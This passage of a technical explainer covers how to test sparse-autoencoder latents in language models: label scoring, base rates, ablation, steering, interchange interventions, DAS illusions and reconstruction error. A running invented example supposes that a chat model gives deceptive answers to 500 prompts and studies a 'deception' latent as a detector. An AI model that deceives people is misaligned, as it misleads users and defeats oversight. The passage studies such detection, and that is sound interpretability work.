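Yes-or-no scores also ignore how strongly a latent is active. To test the effect of this, Zhang and Wang made 80 artificial features, each strongly active on one kind of scene, moderately active on another and inactive on a third. They wrote a correct label for each feature and a wrong one that swapped "strong" and "moderate". The yes-or-no methods scored the correct label higher for at most 22 of the 80 features. A method that predicts strengths on a scale did so for 67, and Zhang and Wang's own method, in which the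 scorer ranks three passages by strength, did so for all 80. They built the test around the kind of error their method is designed to detect, so it doesn't show that their method is better in general.

### The "deception" label and base rates

Suppose a latent labeled "deception" is active on 80% of deceptive texts and 2% of other texts. In a test set with 100 texts of each kind, the label predicts that the latent will be active on all the deceptive texts and none of the others. This prediction is correct for 80 of the deceptive texts and 98 of the others, so the label scores 178 out of 200, or 89%.

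Ordinary text contains much less deception. If 1% of it is deceptive (also invented), 10,000 texts divide up as follows:

| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not deceptive | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The latent is now active on 278 texts, of which only 80, or about 29%, are deceptive. In the balanced set, the figure was 80 out of 82, or 98%. The latent hasn't changed, but there are now 99 times as many non-deceptive texts as deceptive ones, so the 2% of non-deceptive texts that activate it outnumber the 80% of deceptive texts that do.

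Overall accuracy hides this, because the label's predictions match the latent's activity 97.8% of the time on the 10,000 texts, compared with 89% on the balanced set.

Automated scoring often balances the test set by the latent's activity instead, so that half the passages activate it. If those passages are a fair sample of the 278, the label is correct for only 29% of them and for 99.8% of the inactive ones, so its score is about 64%. If the researchers use only the passages that activate the latent most strongly, and these are all lies, the same label scores almost 100%.

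A small test set also can't measure the 2% precisely. If the latent is active on 2 of 100 non-deceptive texts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Even if we know the other two numbers exactly, the share of activity that falls on deceptive text could be from about 10% to 77%.

The content of the other 198 texts also matters. If most of them are stories and honest mistakes, the latent probably tracks false statements and needs a new label. If they have nothing in common, it may be a noisy detector of deception, and counting only strong activations might help.

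### The supposed reasoning latents

Ma and colleagues' study of reasoning latents, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is the most thorough attempt discussed here to show that a set of labels is wrong. They had a mathematical reason to doubt the labels. Suppose that reasoning text always contains a cue such as "wait", which the model represents along one direction at strength 1. The reasoning itself varies from text to text, so its contribution is spread over 100 other directions at around 0.1 each, for a total length of about 1.

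If all these directions are at right angles, the best code under a sparsity penalty λ lowers every strength by λ/2 and sets any strength below λ/2 to zero. With λ at 0.4, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8. Most of the other strengths are below 0.2 and become zero, which leaves only about 1% of the squared length of the reasoning component. A latent for the cue is therefore much easier to keep than anything that represents the reasoning. Ma and colleagues present this as motivation for their experiments, since real SAEs don't start with a perfect dictionary.

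The insertion experiment described earlier tested eight ways of adding a latent's most activating tokens to 64-token web passages, such as putting three at the start or scattering them through the passage. Each latent was classified by the largest of the eight effects.

The range of 45% to 90% for candidates that became more active comes from the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset. In the other eight combinations, the range was 43% to 96%, and the lowest figures came from two older Gemma models. Using the largest of eight effects makes the latents look somewhat more sensitive than a typical insertion would.

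When a latent didn't respond to inserted tokens, a language model guessed what the latent detected and wrote texts to test the guess. One such latent was active on worked explanations that divided a problem into steps. The language model concluded that it responded to words like "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text. The latent was active on instructions for packing china and ironing shirts, but inactive on a reworded calculation of the time between 10:30 and noon.

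The same test on another 117 latents, from three other models, also found no genuine reasoning latents. Ma and colleagues compared the top 100 latents for mathematical reasoning with the top 100 for general questions, in six combinations of Gemma model and layer. In each combination, the two sets shared only 11 to 32 latents. They should overlap more if the latents tracked reasoning in general.

Some of the counterexamples are open to dispute, however. The text about china begins "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately", which describes a plan, and some people would count planning as reasoning. The language model that wrote the counterexamples also made the final classification. And because the passages were only 64 tokens long, the test was unlikely to detect a latent that tracks a longer argument.

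### Whether sensitivity to words refutes a label

Words such as "therefore" are evidence that someone is reasoning. A model that tracked whether a text contained reasoning might reasonably react to them, just as a person would react to "wait, that can't be right" in a recipe. So if inserting such words into text that contains no reasoning activates a latent, the latent is not active *only* on reasoning, but it might still track reasoning imperfectly.

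The size of the effect helps decide between these. In one of the main combinations, inserting words raised the candidates' average strength from 417 to 550, close to the 558 they reached on real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning. A few very active latents apparently account for much of the average, and the words explain only part of the difference for more typical ones.

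Paraphrases are a better test. If a paraphrase keeps the reasoning but the latent is no longer active, the latent can't be tracking reasoning in general. If the latent is also active on text that has the original words without the reasoning, it probably tracks the wording, and a narrower label such as "first-person planning phrases" may well be correct. Ma and colleagues have good evidence against the label "reasoning" for these latents, but they haven't shown that the latents represent nothing.

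### What people find when they check

Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to diagnose the failures among 16,384 latents from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Three language models had written a label for each latent. Each researcher gave a final diagnosis to between 85 and 106 latents by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

| Diagnosis | Share of all latents | Latents judged by hand, per researcher |
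|---|---|---|
| The label fits | 45–51% | 40–61 |
| The latent has no coherent pattern | 43–46% | 16–25 |
| The latent has a pattern that the labels miss | 5–9% | 5–9 |
| Two latents divide one concept arbitrarily | under 0.4% | 14–26 |

Most of the failures in the second column are therefore latents without a coherent pattern, which a better explainer couldn't fix. The exact shares are unreliable, though. Kim and colleagues compared the diagnoses with a reference set of 233 latents, which one of them had labelled with help from a language model. The researchers' judgements had an average F1 score of 0.60 to 0.65 across the categories, but the classifier's had only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contains many ambiguous latents, so the classifier may do better on the rest. The researchers also found many more incoherent latents than missed patterns.

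The automated scores were poor at identifying incoherent latents. When Kim and colleagues used scores alone, 58% of the latents labelled incoherent in the reference set passed as well explained. Their cut-off was an average score of only 0.35, on measures where guessing gives 0.5, so a stricter one would presumably have passed fewer. SAEs with random parts and SAEs trained on random models also score well, which is another reason not to rely on these scores.

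People make mistakes too. One researcher, who read the suggested labels before the passages, rejected the label "missing" for one latent after finding few matches, but later noticed that the passages contained phrases like "citation omitted". This researcher reversed three judgements of this kind, while the two who studied the passages first reversed none.

### Several meanings and near-duplicates

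Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their "no coherent pattern" category may include latents with several clear meanings. Zhang and Wang looked for such latents among what they call an SAE's dominant latents, which on average account for a large share of the total strength of all the latents active on an input. Mislabelling a dominant latent does more damage because the latent appears in more explanations or makes up more of each one.

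Zhang and Wang sampled over 28,000 latents from more than 600 SAEs and had a language model use each latent's label to rank three passages by how strongly they activated the latent. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The model ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. This gap is small, and it was absent for two of the seven kinds of SAE, but it persisted when Zhang and Wang allowed longer labels or compared latents that were active about equally often. On two SAEs chosen for their large gaps, about 10 and 12 percentage points, a yes-or-no score showed almost no gap.

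This is weaker evidence of hidden meanings than it may seem, because a latent with one meaning can also be hard to describe. Zhang and Wang therefore trained SAEs on artificial data with 128 known concepts. On average, the dominant latents had a correlation of 0.45 with the best single concept and 0.62 with the best "either A or B" combination, as we would expect if many of them cover more than one concept. The other latents showed the same pattern with lower correlations, 0.27 and 0.36. Latents with several meanings therefore seem common, but it is less clear that dominant latents are much worse in this respect.

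The evidence that dominant latents are redundant is stronger. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as near-duplicates if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Across SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents had a median of 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per latent as the average active latent.

In one SAE, for example, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they were active on 316 and 57 tokens, and together on only 7. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the same word in its predictions by a similar amount. Separate labels based only on when the latents are active would be accurate but would miss what they have in common.

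### A wrong label or no unit

A label can fail for several reasons. The simplest is that the latent is coherent but the explainer described it badly. For example, if the "deception" latent is active on every false statement, it could still be a unit of computation under the label "false statement".

Other failures suggest that the SAE has divided the activations into the wrong units, which new labels won't fix. A latent for both Socrates and Los Angeles may combine two units that a larger dictionary would separate. The latents for "the" and possessives may be two parts of one unit, in which case their shared direction is a better candidate than either latent.

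Whether a latent is a unit depends on what the model's later steps do with it, and no set of passages can show that. The "giraffe" latent in the drawing network would pass every test in this section, although the network never computes with it. A model might also use a latent that works like a loop counter, even though nobody could write a good label for it from the text that activates it.

### A procedure for testing a label

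For the "deception" latent, a reasonable test would go as follows:

1. **Use held-out texts.** Test the label on texts that played no part in writing it, ideally from a different source. Anyone judging the label should read the passages before seeing it.
2. **Include near misses.** Add short stories, honest mistakes, sarcasm and true statements meant to mislead. Report the results for each kind separately, because a good average can hide a complete failure on one of them.
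3. **Paraphrase in both directions.** Reword lies so that they are still lies but lose their typical vocabulary, and put that vocabulary into honest text. Have people check that the rewording kept the deception, and insert unrelated words into other texts as a control.
4. **Cover the full range of activation.** Sample weak and moderate activations as well as strong ones, and check whether the label predicts which texts activate the latent more strongly.
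5. **Use realistic base rates.** Run the latent on a large random sample of the text it will meet in practice, and count how much of its activity falls on deception. At a base rate of 1%, a latent that catches 80% of deceptive texts must be active on fewer than about one in 1,000 of the others for 90% of its activity to be on deception.

If the label fails and the researchers write a new one, they need to test it on fresh texts, because the texts that showed the old label was wrong will have influenced its replacement.

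## Testing whether the model uses the feature

To find out whether anything later in the model depends on a latent, researchers change the latent's value while the model is running and look at the output. The three standard methods are ablation, steering and interchange interventions. Most disputes about these methods concern whether showing that a latent influences the output is enough to show that the model normally uses it.

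### Three ways to change a latent

Suppose a latent has direction *d*, and its strength in the activation *x* is *c*. If researchers change the strength to α and leave everything else alone, including the reconstruction error, the new activation is

$$x' = x + (\alpha - c)\,d$$

All three methods fit this formula, with different values of α.

| Method | Value of α | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | zero, or the latent's average strength | necessity: whether the behaviour depends on the latent |
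| Steering | a value the researchers choose, often a large one | sufficiency: whether the latent can produce the behaviour |
| Interchange intervention | the latent's strength on another input | whether the latent carries the information that differs between the two inputs |

If a behaviour becomes much weaker after ablation, it depended on the latent under those conditions. The choice of α matters because a latent whose strength is always between 4 and 6 never reaches zero in ordinary operation, so setting it to zero may disrupt the model for that reason alone. The average is usually a safer choice. A model may use a latent even if ablating it changes nothing. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when researchers remove one part of a large language model, other parts that are normally inactive can compensate.

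Steering can show that a latent is enough to produce a behaviour, but only at the strengths and in the contexts tested. An interchange intervention is usually gentler, because it sets the latent to a value that the latent takes on another input. Giving the latent its value from a lie while the model processes an honest statement tests sufficiency, and the reverse swap tests necessity.

None of these results establishes *specificity*, meaning that the intervention changes the intended behaviour and little else. To test for it, researchers have to measure behaviours that shouldn't change and repeat the intervention on a control. Success alone can be easy to achieve. On the Paris-to-Tokyo editing test, SAEs whose directions had to stay near random starting points did as well as fully trained ones.

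### Swapping a sum

Arithmetic gives a clear example of an interchange intervention. Suppose a language model correctly completes "2 * (3 + 5) =" with 16 and "3 * (2 + 1) =" with 9, and we suspect that part of its activation holds the sum in the brackets. To test this, we run the model on "2 * (3 + 5) =" but replace that part with the value it had on "3 * (2 + 1) =". If we're right, the model should now multiply 2 by 3 instead of by 8 and answer 6.

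This is a severe test because 6 isn't the answer to either problem, and the obvious rival hypotheses predict other numbers.

| What the replaced part holds | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The sum in the brackets | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Nothing relevant | 16 |
| The final answer | 9 |
| The number outside the brackets | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| The left-hand number in the brackets | 2 × (2 + 5) = 14 |
| The right-hand number in the brackets | 2 × (3 + 1) = 8 |

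One success could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of problems. The two problems in each pair must have corresponding parts, which limits the problems researchers can use. For example, "(1 + 2) * (3 + 5) =" contains two sums, so it's unclear which one the swap should replace. If researchers leave out such cases, they make the test easier for their hypothesis to pass.

### The "deception" latent on 500 prompts

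Hypotheses about deception don't predict an output as exact as "6", so researchers usually compare rates of deception. Suppose that in the invented example they give the chat model 500 prompts designed to elicit deception. They run the prompts three times: once on the unchanged model, once with the "deception" latent ablated, and once with a matched control latent ablated. The control is active about as often and as strongly on these prompts, but its label is unrelated to truth or falsehood. They also score the model's fiction writing under each condition. All the numbers are invented.

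| | Deceptive answers | Change in fiction-writing score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 200 (40%) | |
| "Deception" latent ablated | 140 (28%) | −11 points |
| Control latent ablated | 185 (37%) | −1 point |

The latent contributes to the model's deception, since ablating it leaves 9 percentage points fewer deceptive answers than ablating the control. The 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 15 points if we treat the two runs as independent samples. Without the control, the researchers would have attributed the full fall of 12 points to the latent. The latent isn't necessary for all of the model's deception, since 140 deceptive answers remain after it is ablated. Other latents and the reconstruction error may carry some of the same information.

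Removing the latent made the stories score much worse, and the control suggests that removing just any latent doesn't have this effect. The researchers had agreed that this result would count against "deception" and for the rival explanation, "any invented or false statement", so they should drop the "deception" label.

A latent for vivid storytelling might produce the same results, so the researchers still need to test that explanation. They could ablate the latent while the model retells a true event. This should change the retelling if the latent represents vivid storytelling, but not if it represents invented statements.

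### Amplifying a latent far above normal

The best-known steering demonstration is Golden Gate Claude. In May 2024, Anthropic amplified a latent connected with the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and the model brought up the bridge whatever users asked about. This was striking evidence that the latent could influence the model's output, and it drew many researchers to SAEs. Anthropic didn't compare the method with simple alternatives, such as a prompt telling the model to talk about the bridge.

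The demonstration is much weaker evidence that the model normally uses the latent, because Anthropic raised it far above its ordinary level. Such large increases are common in the field. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

Amplifying a latent far beyond its usual range can produce effects that ordinary values don't. Suppose a latent's strength never exceeds 10 on normal text, and its direction has a cosine of 0.1 with another feature's direction. At strength 10, the latent adds 1 to the other feature's reading, which later layers may well filter out as interference. At strength 100, it adds 10, as if the other feature were strongly active, and some of the change in the output may come from that feature. Even if the effect comes from the amplified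 direction, the "giraffe" latent in the drawing network would pass the same test.

A better test would keep the latent's activation within its ordinary range. For example, researchers could ask the model where the Golden Gate Bridge is and check whether ablating the latent makes the answer worse without changing answers about other landmarks.

### Steering on a benchmark

In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, which compares methods of steering a model towards a concept. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem", while the researchers steer it towards a concept such as baseball. GPT-4o then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction, and for including the concept naturally. If the ratings are *a*, *b* and *c*, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

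$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

A perfect answer scores 2. If one rating drops to 1, the score is 1.5, and if any rating is 0, the score is 0. An answer that is about baseball but isn't the requested poem therefore scores 0.

On AxBench, SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and prompting did much better than any method that changes the model's internals. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this underrates SAEs. AxBench relied on labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball".

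For each latent in their Gemma-2-9B SAEs, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active, and checked how well this share predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags, dropped latents that scored poorly on a quick estimate of their influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one value for all.

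Latents chosen this way steered almost as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights. The latents still did worse than prompting, so Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a *partial* rebuttal. They add that prompting can seem an unfair comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions.

The two results are compatible because a dictionary can contain some latents that steer well even if a latent picked by its automatic label often doesn't. But finding the good ones took a dataset in which people had already tagged the concepts, so this approach loses one of the main attractions of SAEs, the chance of finding features nobody had thought to look for.

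Neither result settles whether latents are units of computation. Successful steering shows what happens when someone adds a latent's direction to the activations. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that this would confirm what we might consider the latent's "ground truth" label, but the model may still never use that direction on ordinary inputs. Prompting steers best, and it doesn't identify any internal part. Conversely, a latent that works like a loop counter could be a genuine unit and still do badly on AxBench, because it gives the model no concept to write about.

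### Latents that steer but never switch on

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a small study by an independent researcher, contains a clear case of steering with latents that are not ordinarily active. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. For each of these 22 features, Bal found the latent whose direction was closest, ignoring sign, and checked whether it was active when only that feature was present.

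Bal's forum post *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in a deliberately poor SAE, the closest latent was never active for 17 of the 22 features. The post's title reports this as 77% of "recovered" features, which is misleading because some of the 22 closest latents were poor matches. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as reaching the study's own threshold for recovery, a cosine of 0.90. A more reproducible rerun, which counted only matches above the threshold, found 3 inactive latents out of 18 in the poor SAE and 2 out of 22 in a good one.

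All five cases have the same cause. The toy network stores some pairs of features in almost exactly opposite directions, and the SAE learned one latent for each pair. In ordinary operation the latent's strength is never negative, so it is active for one feature and never for its opposite, but a comparison that ignores signs counts it as a match for both. Ablating the latent had no effect on the opposite feature. When Bal forced the latent's strength to be negative, the opposite feature's output rose by more than 100 times the average change in the other outputs.

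A latent pointing the wrong way was arguably never a match, and checking signs would have removed all five cases. The study also used toy networks and only one training run for each SAE in the rerun. On GPT-2 small, Bal found just seven matches using a looser threshold of 0.50, and one of them was inactive. We can therefore infer little about SAEs on real models from the percentages. But the study does suggest a simple check, which is to confirm that a latent is active on the test inputs before ablating it. Setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing, and a successful steering experiment won't reveal that the latent was inactive.

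### Learning which direction to patch

The methods so far test a direction that researchers already have. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a direction by looking for one that gives the right result when patched. The patch is

$$b' = b + R^{\top}(R\,s - R\,b)$$

Here *b* is the activation on the input the model is answering, called the base, and *s* is the activation on the other input, called the source. The rows of the matrix *R* are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. *Rb* and *Rs* are the components of *b* and *s* along those directions. The formula replaces the base's components with the source's and leaves the rest of the base activation unchanged.

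For example, suppose *R* contains the single direction (0.6, 0.8), the base is (2, 1) and the source is (0, 5). The readings are 2 for the base and 4 for the source. The patch moves the base along the direction by the difference, 2, which gives (3.2, 2.6). The new activation has a reading of 4, like the source, and its component perpendicular to the direction still comes from the base.

To learn *R* for the arithmetic problems, researchers would:

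1. Write a short program that adds the numbers in the brackets and then multiplies.
2. Use the program to calculate the right answer after each swap, such as 6.
3. Patch the model's activations with the current *R* and see what it answers.
4. Adjust *R* to make the program's answer more likely, without changing the model's own weights.

They then measure how often the patched model gives the program's answer on new pairs, which they call interchange intervention accuracy.

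SAE training ignores what the model does with a direction. DAS has almost the opposite weakness. It selects a direction only by its effect on the output, so it may pick one that the model doesn't normally use. It can also find only what someone has already thought to write into the program.

### A patch through a dormant route

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda show how this can happen in a tiny network that copies its input to its output. The network stores the input as three numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

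| | Disconnected number | Dormant number | Signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Input of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input of 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input of 1, after the patch | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The disconnected number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The dormant number could affect the output but is always zero. Only the signal carries information from the input to the output.

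The patch in the bottom row uses the direction halfway between the disconnected and dormant numbers, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The reading along this direction is 0.71 for the input of 1 and 2.12 for the input of 3. Replacing 0.71 with 2.12 adds 1 to both numbers. The output becomes 3, just as it would if the patch had replaced the signal, even though the patch leaves the signal unchanged. This happens because the disconnected number differs between the inputs, and the patch carries that difference into the dormant number, which affects the output.

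Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced the circuit, or chain of components, behind this ability. The circuit passes on a signal about the order of the names, and a block of 3,072 neurons in layer 8 contributes very little to it.

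DAS found a direction among the block's neurons that seemed to carry the signal. Patching it removed 47% of the model's average preference for the correct name. Yet patching the whole block strengthened the preference by 8%, and a large effect from part of a block is suspicious when the whole block lacks it. Makelov and colleagues then removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero. This should have made little difference if the rest of the direction carried the signal, but the effect fell from 47% to 13.5%.

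When applied to the residual stream, DAS found a direction that passed a similar check. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 141%, so on average the model preferred the wrong name. Removing the disconnected part lowered the reduction only to 128%. DAS can therefore find a direction that the model uses, but its score alone doesn't show whether it has found one.

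Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the structure in the supposed illusions is real. This must be right in one sense, because the patch works through the model's own weights. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in the copying network, because if we rotate the axes of the hidden layer, the "illusory" direction can take over the role of the signal. But they argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

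They also consider the explanation that the block contains two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel out, and that the patch changes only one of them. They find this unlikely because nearly every block like this between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

A pathway that no ordinary input activates counts as part of the model's mechanism if the claim is only that the direction can influence the output, but not if the claim is that later steps use the direction in ordinary operation. Patching an SAE latent should be less likely to activate such a pathway, since training doesn't select latents for their effect on the output. The risk returns if researchers try thousands of latents and report the one whose patch works best.

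### Activations outside the normal range

A dormant route is one example of a broader problem: an intervention can produce an activation unlike any the model produces itself. Grant and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable when researchers swap individual coordinates between activations. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the horizontal coordinate from (1, 0) and the vertical coordinate from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the origin. Enough swaps will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

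Grant and colleagues also measured the shift in language models for three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and DAS. All three moved activations away from their normal distribution. Ablating a single latent can have the same effect. If researchers remove "dog" but leave "golden retriever" active, they create a combination the model may never produce.

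Such a shift isn't always harmful. If the next layer multiplies the activation *x* by weights *W*, and the shift *v* satisfies *Wv* = 0, then *W*(*x* + *v*) = *Wx* and the layer calculates the same result. Whether other shifts matter depends on the claim the intervention is meant to support.

In the harmful cases, the network can produce the correct output through a computation it doesn't use on normal inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that assigns an input to class A whenever any of three units is active. One unit adds the first two numbers in the activation, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is positive. The result is 0 for the two class A activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and negative for the two class B activations, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so the unit is off for every normal input.

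The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's result is now 0.5, so it switches on and the network outputs "A", even though the two units that normally signal class A stay off. Someone who looked only at the output would wrongly think they had found how the network recognises class A.

The damage can also appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the patched activation gives the expected answer in some contexts but a third answer, C, in others, even though those contexts alone would not have caused it. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend testing an intervention in different contexts and also reporting how far it moves the activations.

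Grant and colleagues also tried to keep the activations DAS produces closer to the normal range. For each patch, they averaged ordinary activations that already had the values the patch was meant to produce, and penalised DAS for moving away from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the shift from normal activations without lowering DAS's accuracy. In small artificial networks, training with this penalty alone gave directions that worked better on new classes. Grant and colleagues warn that staying closer to normal activations makes hidden routes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

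### When any algorithm fits

DAS assumes that the information lies along directions. A model might store it in a more complicated form, which a more flexible search could find. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the search becomes meaningless if there is no limit on its flexibility.

Sutter and colleagues allow any reversible function in place of the matrix *R*. A patch then applies the function to the activations, swaps some of the resulting numbers, and applies the function's inverse. They prove that for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, some reversible function makes every swap have exactly the effect the algorithm predicts.

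The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as finite pieces of text can, and that the algorithm's steps can follow the order of the network's layers. It also assumes that different inputs always give different activations, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output. Because each activation identifies its input, the function can in effect carry out the algorithm itself and compute the algorithm's value at that point. It can also return an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, since every output is reachable.

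This also happens in practice, even when the network can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the Mary and John task. Their flexible functions reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. The functions also matched the algorithm fairly well to the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task.

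Linear maps gave more plausible results. In the largest model, they came close to a perfect score only after the model was trained, and their scores rose roughly in step with its performance. Intuitively this favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the intuition formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

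Changing a single SAE latent is a linear intervention, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but the same caution does. One way to check whether a successful patch was a severe test is to run the same search on a model with random weights.

### Testing on new cases

The main defence of learned interventions is that real structure should generalise to new cases. Researchers who developed DAS have compared it with random baselines since their earliest work, and some of them argue that what it finds in random networks doesn't generalise meaningfully.

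Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this. Their flexible functions failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. A function that had captured how a model handles the order of names should have worked on new ones too. But the same functions worked on ordinary held-out sentences, so splitting one dataset at random isn't a hard enough test. The new cases have to differ in some way that matters, such as larger numbers in the arithmetic problems, or a kind of deception missing from the prompts the researchers used to choose the latent. Researchers also have to keep some relevant examples out of training so that they have new ones to test.

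A patch can generalise to new inputs and still work through a dormant route. In the copying network, the illusory patch gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs, so testing new inputs would not expose it. Grant and colleagues found, in small artificial networks, that directions which moved activations further from normal tended to transfer less well, so the two problems may often occur together. It is still better to check for a dormant route directly, by removing the part of the direction that later weights ignore and seeing whether the effect survives.

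## Measuring what the features leave out, and comparing other units

A dictionary never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so some of the activation would remain unexplained even if every latent passed every test so far. The model may rely on that unexplained part for the behaviour researchers want to understand. They therefore need to measure it and check whether units other than latents would leave less unexplained.

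### Running the model on the reconstruction

Explained variance is a poor measure of what is missing, because it treats every part of the activation alike, whether or not later layers use it. A more direct test looks at the model's predictions:

1. Run the model on some text and record its loss, which measures how badly it predicts each next token.
2. Run the same text again, but replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the remaining layers continue from there.
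3. Compare the two losses.

In bits, a rise of 1 means that the model typically gives the correct token half the probability it gave before.

Researchers often convert the result into a percentage by comparing it with a run in which they set the whole activation to zero. Suppose the loss is 3 bits normally, 3.3 with the reconstruction and 12 with the activation set to zero. The reconstruction then recovers 8.7 of the 9 bits, or 97%. The percentage is this high mainly because setting the activation to zero raises the loss so much.

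An average can also hide a large error on the behaviour of interest. If a behaviour depends on one token in 10,000, and the reconstruction raises the loss on those tokens by 10 bits, the correct token becomes about 1,000 times less likely in those cases, but the average loss rises by only 0.001 bits. Such errors are plausible because SAEs tend to miss rare features. Researchers explaining a particular behaviour should therefore measure the loss separately on examples of that behaviour.

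### Patterns in the error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that the error has a good deal of structure, so it is not just noise that researchers might reasonably ignore. For SAEs on two Gemma models and a Llama model, they tried to predict each SAE's error from the original activation using only a linear map. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Similar predictions of the error's squared length explained 70% to 95% of the variance. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

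Larger dictionaries seem less likely to remove the part that the linear map can't predict. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, this part stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on it, the reconstructions were worse and the latents harder to interpret than when they trained on the predictable part. It still raised the model's loss about as much as its size would suggest. They think it contains fewer features that a larger SAE could learn. It may contain structure that isn't a sparse sum of directions, but the experiments don't establish what that structure is.

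SAE errors also change a model's predictions more than random errors of equal size do. In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that the change was 2 to 4.5 times as large. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, repeated the test on a 3-billion-parameter model and found a factor of about 3.

When later researchers compared SAE errors with shifts along the difference between two real activations, instead of with random errors, the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. A random direction in a large space mostly misses the directions in which activations vary, so it may have little effect on later layers. SAE errors are therefore probably not peculiar, but they still disturb the model about as much as a real change in its activations would.

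Claflin proposes instead that the error contains information about how features combine. For example, "surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety, and a plain sum of directions may not capture the difference. Claflin added two components to the SAE, one that could multiply latents' strengths together and one that could only add them. Trained jointly with the SAE, the two components cut the disturbance to the model's predictions by 51.9%, but the additive component alone cut it by 50.9%. This is better evidence that the SAE was missing ordinary linear structure than that combinations are the main problem.

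### Certifying the reconstruction

A measured loss applies only to the text in the test. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, wanted a guarantee about new text from the same source. They derive an upper limit on the original model's loss that goes through the SAE:

$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

*R*(*M*) is the original model's average loss. The three terms on the right are:

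- **The proxy's loss, *R*(*h*).** The proxy is the model running on the SAE's reconstruction, using only latents that were active on a separate calibration text.
- **The reconstruction gap, *ε*.** This is the average difference in loss, ignoring its sign, between the original model and the model running on the full reconstruction.
- **The mismatch, *Δη*.** On a share *η* of new inputs, the SAE needs a latent that never appeared in the calibration text. *Δ* is the largest difference in loss that this could cause.

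The inequality holds because swapping in the reconstruction changes the average loss by at most *ε*, and leaving out the unseen latents matters only on a share *η* of inputs. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate all three terms from samples and add a safety margin that shrinks as the samples grow. They also mix every prediction in equal parts with a uniform distribution over all tokens, because otherwise the loss could be infinite and no guarantee would be possible. The mixing also limits how much a confident mistake can add to the loss.

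They call a certificate meaningful if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly. They also calculate a stricter certificate, which allows for every possible choice of the same number of latents. The table gives the results in bits, at the first sample size where the stricter certificate was meaningful.

| Model | Original loss | Proxy's loss | Certificate | Stricter certificate | Uniform guess |
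|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.19 | 7.39 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 |
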